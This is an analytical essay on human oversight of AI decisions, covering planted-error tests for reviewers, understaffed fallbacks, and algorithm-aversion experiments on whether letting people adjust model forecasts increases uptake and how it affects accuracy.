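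Frequent errors would keep reviewers alert, but EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) treats a system that often needs human correction as unfit for use until its makers have fixed it. The checklist instead recommends planting artificial errors where this can't harm anyone, and recording how quickly and accurately reviewers respond. Airports have done this for years by adding images of fictional weapons to X-rays of real luggage. Planted errors give reviewers something to find and let their employer measure the share they miss, a figure absent from most claims about human oversight. The planted errors have to resemble the AI's real mistakes, because a reviewer who catches every obvious one could still miss a subtle error in a real case.

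### Whether anyone is there to take over

The EDPS checklist also includes a maximum workload for each shift, regular tests of how well people decide without the system, and the power to halt it without fear of reprisal. All of these cost money, so a company may describe a fallback in its documents without having one in practice. Shelby (2026) writes of financial firms in *The AI Resilience Gap* that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". In his view, human oversight counts only if the people are in place, can still do the work without the AI and practise it often enough.

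One of his examples is a bank whose AI assistant answers customers' questions, with a call centre as backup. Suppose the bank gets 10,000 questions a day, the assistant passes 1,000 to staff, and each takes a person ten minutes. If each person works seven hours a day, the bank needs about 24 people. If the assistant breaks down, the bank needs about 238. A bank that has cut its call centre to 24 people can handle the doubtful questions but not a failure of the whole system, although its risk register may list the call centre as the fallback for both.

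This kind of fallback can disappear without anyone deciding to remove it. Each year the assistant works well, the bank replaces fewer of the staff who leave, and those who remain have handled fewer ordinary questions. The AI can also get worse while still answering on time, so nobody realises that staff should have taken over. Shelby therefore wants firms to decide in advance how inaccurate a system may become before they count it as failed, and to test the fallback by using it. For example, the bank could switch the assistant off during a normal working day to see how many customers its staff could serve.

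## Whether the offer of a human makes people use AI

A bank can advertise that customers may speak to a person at any time, even if it has too few staff to replace its AI assistant, and the promise may persuade many of them to use the assistant. Conversely, a hospital that has radiologists check a random sample of the X-rays its software cleared will catch some mistakes, but the checks won't reassure patients who never hear about them. So evidence that a fallback makes AI safer is weak evidence that it makes people use AI, and vice versa.

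In the Gallup survey, far more Americans were comfortable with AI making medical decisions if a doctor could override the AI, but the question was hypothetical. Experiments that pay people for accurate forecasts are a better test of what people would choose, although the stakes are only a few dollars.

### Forecasts that people can adjust

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to predict how American high school students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. A statistical model also predicted the rankings, and participants learned that it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Before making 20 forecasts, they chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus. The researchers randomly decided whether people who chose the model could change its forecasts, and by how much.

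An earlier version of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, also describes the same experiment with airline passenger numbers. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues repeated it with hourly bike rentals in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025). The table shows the share of people who chose the model.

| Forecast | No changes possible | Changes possible |
|---|---|---|
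| Test scores, 288 people | 32% | 76% (each forecast by up to 10 percentiles); 73% (10 of the 20 forecasts by any amount) |
| Test scores, 816 people | 47% | 71% (up to 10 percentiles); 71% (up to 5); 68% (up to 2) |
| Airline passengers, 1,040 people | 47% | 75% (each forecast by up to 5 ranks); 77% (10 of the 20 forecasts by any amount) |
| Bike rentals, 280 people | 51% | 74% (each forecast by up to 50 bikes) |

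(In all but the second experiment, another group saw the model's forecasts and could use them however they liked, so its members had no choice to make.)

The second row is the most striking because about as many people chose to use the model when they could move its forecasts by 2 percentiles as when they could move them by 10, although 2 percentiles can hardly correct a model that is off by 17.5. Participants with the 2-percentile limit changed the forecasts by only 1.3 percentiles on average. They seem to have wanted some control much more than the power to fix large mistakes.

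Seeing how the model worked had much less effect. Bohlen and colleagues showed some participants graphs of how temperature, time of day and other factors affected its forecasts. Of these, 64% chose the model, compared with 60% of those who saw no graphs, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Letting people adjust forecasts also made them more willing to use forecasts from another person, not just from an algorithm. In a further experiment with 2,014 people, some could choose the model's forecasts and others could choose another person's. The option to adjust raised the share choosing the model from 46% to 69%, and the share choosing the other person from 21% to 41%. People apparently dislike committing themselves to anyone else's judgement, whether a machine's or a human's.

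### What the adjustments did to accuracy

In both test-score experiments in the table, people who could adjust the model made smaller errors than people who couldn't. They did better because more of them used the model, not because their changes improved it. With bike rentals, the average error fell from 128 to 110 bikes, but the model's average error was about 80. Still, 68 of the 280 participants beat the model, and 67 of those 68 had access to its predictions.

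How much people could change the model's forecasts affected accuracy even when it didn't affect how often they chose the model. In the airline experiment, people who could change ten forecasts by any amount chose the model far more often than those who couldn't change any, but they were no more accurate. This is worrying for human fallback, because a doctor who can override an AI can usually depart from its answer by any amount.

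Dietvorst and colleagues examined this more closely with another 818 people. In the first round, the researchers randomly assigned the method of forecasting. People who had to accept the model's forecasts were more accurate than people who could change them freely, but less satisfied. In the second round, participants picked their own method:

- people who adjusted the model by up to 10 percentiles were off by 17.9 on average;
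- people who used the model unchanged were off by 18.2;
- people who adjusted it freely were off by 20.3;
- people who ignored it were off by 24.5.

These people had selected themselves, so part of the difference may reflect how careful they were. But having some control at first seemed to make people more willing to give it up. Of those who could adjust the model in the first round, 30% chose to use it unchanged in the second, compared with 12% of those who had been forced to use it unchanged in the first. One possible reason is that those who were forced had made no forecasts yet, so they hadn't found out how hard the task was.

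### A choice between an algorithm and an equally accurate person

The people in these experiments mostly chose between a model and themselves, so overconfidence could explain some of their reluctance. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) instead had people choose between the model and another person. They recruited 292 people in Switzerland, most of them students at the technical university ETH Zurich, and gave them the same test-score task. Before each of four blocks of five forecasts, participants chose whose recommendations to receive. They knew that the model and the other person were both off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. The researchers also selected only human recommendations that were within 2 percentiles of the model's.

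One group of 108 people had to submit the recommendation unchanged. They chose the algorithm 66% of the time, the opposite of algorithm aversion. The other 184 could monitor and adjust each recommendation, which raised the share by 7 percentage points, to about 73%. They also rated their confidence in their forecasts at 48 out of 100, compared with 41 in the first group.

The second group knew that 40% of the time they would receive recommendations from the source they hadn't chosen, whereas the first group always got its choice. The two groups therefore differed in more than the power to adjust. This difference probably doesn't explain the rise, because if it had made the second group choose more carelessly, their share would have moved towards 50%.

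Accuracy, however, was lower with adjustments. The average error was 18.0 percentiles with them and 17.4 without. Participants adjusted 63% of the recommendations, but they adjusted the worst ones slightly less often. They changed 60% of the least accurate quarter, which were off by at least 26 percentiles, and 64% of the rest. Their changes to the worst recommendations were also smaller, averaging 9.6 percentiles compared with 11.3 for the rest.

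Sele and Chugunova conclude that human monitors failed to act as an "emergency brake". They did fail in this experiment, but the task gave them little chance to succeed. The model made its largest errors on students whose results were surprising, such as one with an unpromising profile who did very well. Participants saw only the profile that the model had used, so they had no way to spot such a student. A doctor who can examine the patient is better placed to notice when a model is wrong.

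Participants also never found out whether their changes had helped. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a re-analysis of 74 studies, found that people and AI did relatively better together when people received feedback on outcomes. In Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*, Sele and Chugunova write that the balance between uptake and accuracy depends on how reliable the algorithm is, how expert the monitor is and what information they can use.

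### When more use makes up for worse decisions

The two sets of experiments seem to disagree about whether human control improves accuracy, but they measured different things. Control has a benefit when people switch from something worse to the algorithm, and a cost when they spoil its answers. Control improves accuracy overall if

rise in the share using the algorithm × how much better it is than the alternative > share using it × error added by adjustments.

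In the first experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, the share of people who chose the model rose from 32% to 76% when they could adjust its forecasts. If the model's forecasts are 6.3 percentiles more accurate than people's own, as they were among those who picked their own method, this increase reduces average error by 0.44 × 6.3 ≈ 2.8 percentiles. Adjustments could then add up to 2.8 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 3.6 percentiles of error, on average among people using the model, before control did more harm than good. Free adjustment added only about 2 percentiles.

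Sele and Chugunova made the algorithm and the person equally accurate, so switching to the algorithm could not improve accuracy, and only the harm from adjustments could show up in the results. But even if the person had been 6.3 percentiles less accurate, a 7-point rise in use of the algorithm would have reduced the average error by only 0.07 × 6.3 ≈ 0.4 percentiles. Adjustments that added about 0.6 percentiles of error would have cancelled that benefit, and the actual adjustments added roughly that much.

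An organisation should therefore expect a human fallback to help most when many people refuse an AI that is much better than what they use instead. If most people would accept the AI without one, the harm from letting a human change its answers may outweigh the benefit of the extra users.

### Remedies that need no human

Human control is only one way to make people more willing to use AI. *Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) combined 89 results from 32 experiments on remedies for algorithm aversion. The average effect was 0.23, on a scale similar to the *d* used earlier, so a randomly chosen person who received a remedy had about a 56% chance of being more favourable to the algorithm than one who didn't. Some remedies changed the algorithm, some worked on the user, and others changed the context in which people met the algorithm. Those that changed the context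 had the largest effect, at 0.55, or about a 65% chance.

Capogrosso and colleagues consider it especially promising to tell people how many others found the algorithm useful and to describe the task in more objective terms. These remedies are cheap, but they don't prevent mistakes.

Another easy remedy is to tell people that an algorithm learns. *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) reports five experiments in which 1,167 people doing financial or healthcare tasks used algorithms with a "learning" label more than algorithms without one. This fits the earlier finding that people trust an algorithm more after seeing it improve. The label is fair if the product learns from its mistakes, but a supplier could also put it on a product that hardly changes.

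In their meta-analysis, Li and colleagues found no detectable effect on acceptance from having users participate in or oversee the AI's work, after adjusting for other differences between studies. However, their category was broad enough to include users who only supplied the AI with data. Involvement could also put some people off by giving them more work and attract others by giving them more control, and the two effects might cancel out.

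### People affected by someone else's decision

Unlike a forecaster who can adjust a model herself, a patient or loan applicant is usually promised that a professional will check the AI's decision. Xia, Tomaino and colleagues (2023), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 295 people to imagine applying for a bank loan and to choose between having a human review the decision before they received it and being able to appeal to a human afterwards. When an algorithm made the first decision, people preferred the review beforehand.

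Preferring a review beforehand to an appeal may be a mistake from the applicant's point of view. Suppose an algorithm approves 70 of 100 applicants, and a human reviewer would reverse 10% of its approvals and 10% of its refusals. With a review beforehand, the reviewer turns 7 approvals into refusals and 3 refusals into approvals, so 66 people get a loan. With an appeal, only the 30 who were refused ask for a review, so 73 people get a loan. In a second study with 974 people, Xia and colleagues pointed out that a reviewer could also overturn a favourable decision, and this shifted preferences slightly towards the appeal. However, waiting for an appeal can cause hardship for someone who needs the money now.

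All of these applicants were imaginary. Such studies are typical of the field, as only 7 of the 287 results that Li and colleagues combined came from real-world settings. Patients and passengers do make real choices about AI, but we can't necessarily tell from those choices what difference the human makes. Women in the NHS breast screening trial can opt out of AI, but a specialist sees every scan, so we don't know how many would opt out if no specialist looked. Waymo's passengers choose to ride in driverless cars, but every car can call on remote staff.

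A clinic could learn more by having a doctor review every AI decision but mentioning the review on only half of its invitations, chosen at random. Any difference in how many patients accepted would come from mentioning the doctor. The experiment would make nobody less safe, since every patient would get the same protection.

### Reassurance without protection

A fallback that reassures people without protecting them can do harm by persuading them to use a dangerous system. Take the doctors from earlier, who seriously harm 5 patients in every 10,000, and suppose that only 10% of patients accept an AI by itself. The clinic adds a reviewer who approves everything, and 60% now accept it. The number of patients harmed per 10,000 changes as follows:

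- if the AI harms 3 in 10,000, the total falls from 4.8 to 3.8;
- if the AI harms 8 in 10,000, the total rises from 5.3 to 6.8.

So a useless reviewer can save lives if the AI is already safer than the doctors. But the patients accepted the AI because they believed somebody was checking it. They might have refused if they had known the truth, and the clinic has no right to make that choice for them. The clinic would also have less reason to find a reviewer who catches mistakes, since the useless one attracts just as many patients.

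This can happen without anyone intending it, because wrong advice from an AI can sway even a reviewer who is trying to catch mistakes. A clinic that advertises human review should therefore measure how many of the AI's mistakes its reviewers catch and tell patients the result.

People may want a human for reasons other than accuracy. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, distinguishes reluctance based on beliefs about ability from a dislike of choosing algorithms as such. *Just Because We Can, Doesn't Mean We Should* argues that researchers often see only bias and irrationality in refusals that may reflect people's values. Someone refused a loan may want to explain her circumstances to a person who can understand them and has to answer for the decision. She can reasonably value this even if the human is slightly less accurate than the software.

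Sele and Chugunova's participants may have felt the same. They were asked how often a human should monitor algorithms that make important decisions, and answered 75 on average on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always). The researchers suggest that participants either didn't realise that monitoring reduced accuracy or were willing to accept the loss. Only the second would be a considered preference for control, and the experiment can't distinguish the two.

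This is a good defence of a fallback that makes decisions somewhat less accurate, provided that people know it does. It doesn't justify a reviewer who approves everything, because applicants haven't really been heard if the reviewer can't or won't change the decision. It also matters who bears the consequences when someone uses their control badly. Participants who made a good forecast worse lost part of their own bonus, but when a doctor wrongly overrides an AI, the patient suffers. The doctor's wish to stay in control is therefore a much weaker reason for a fallback than the patient's wish to have a doctor involved.
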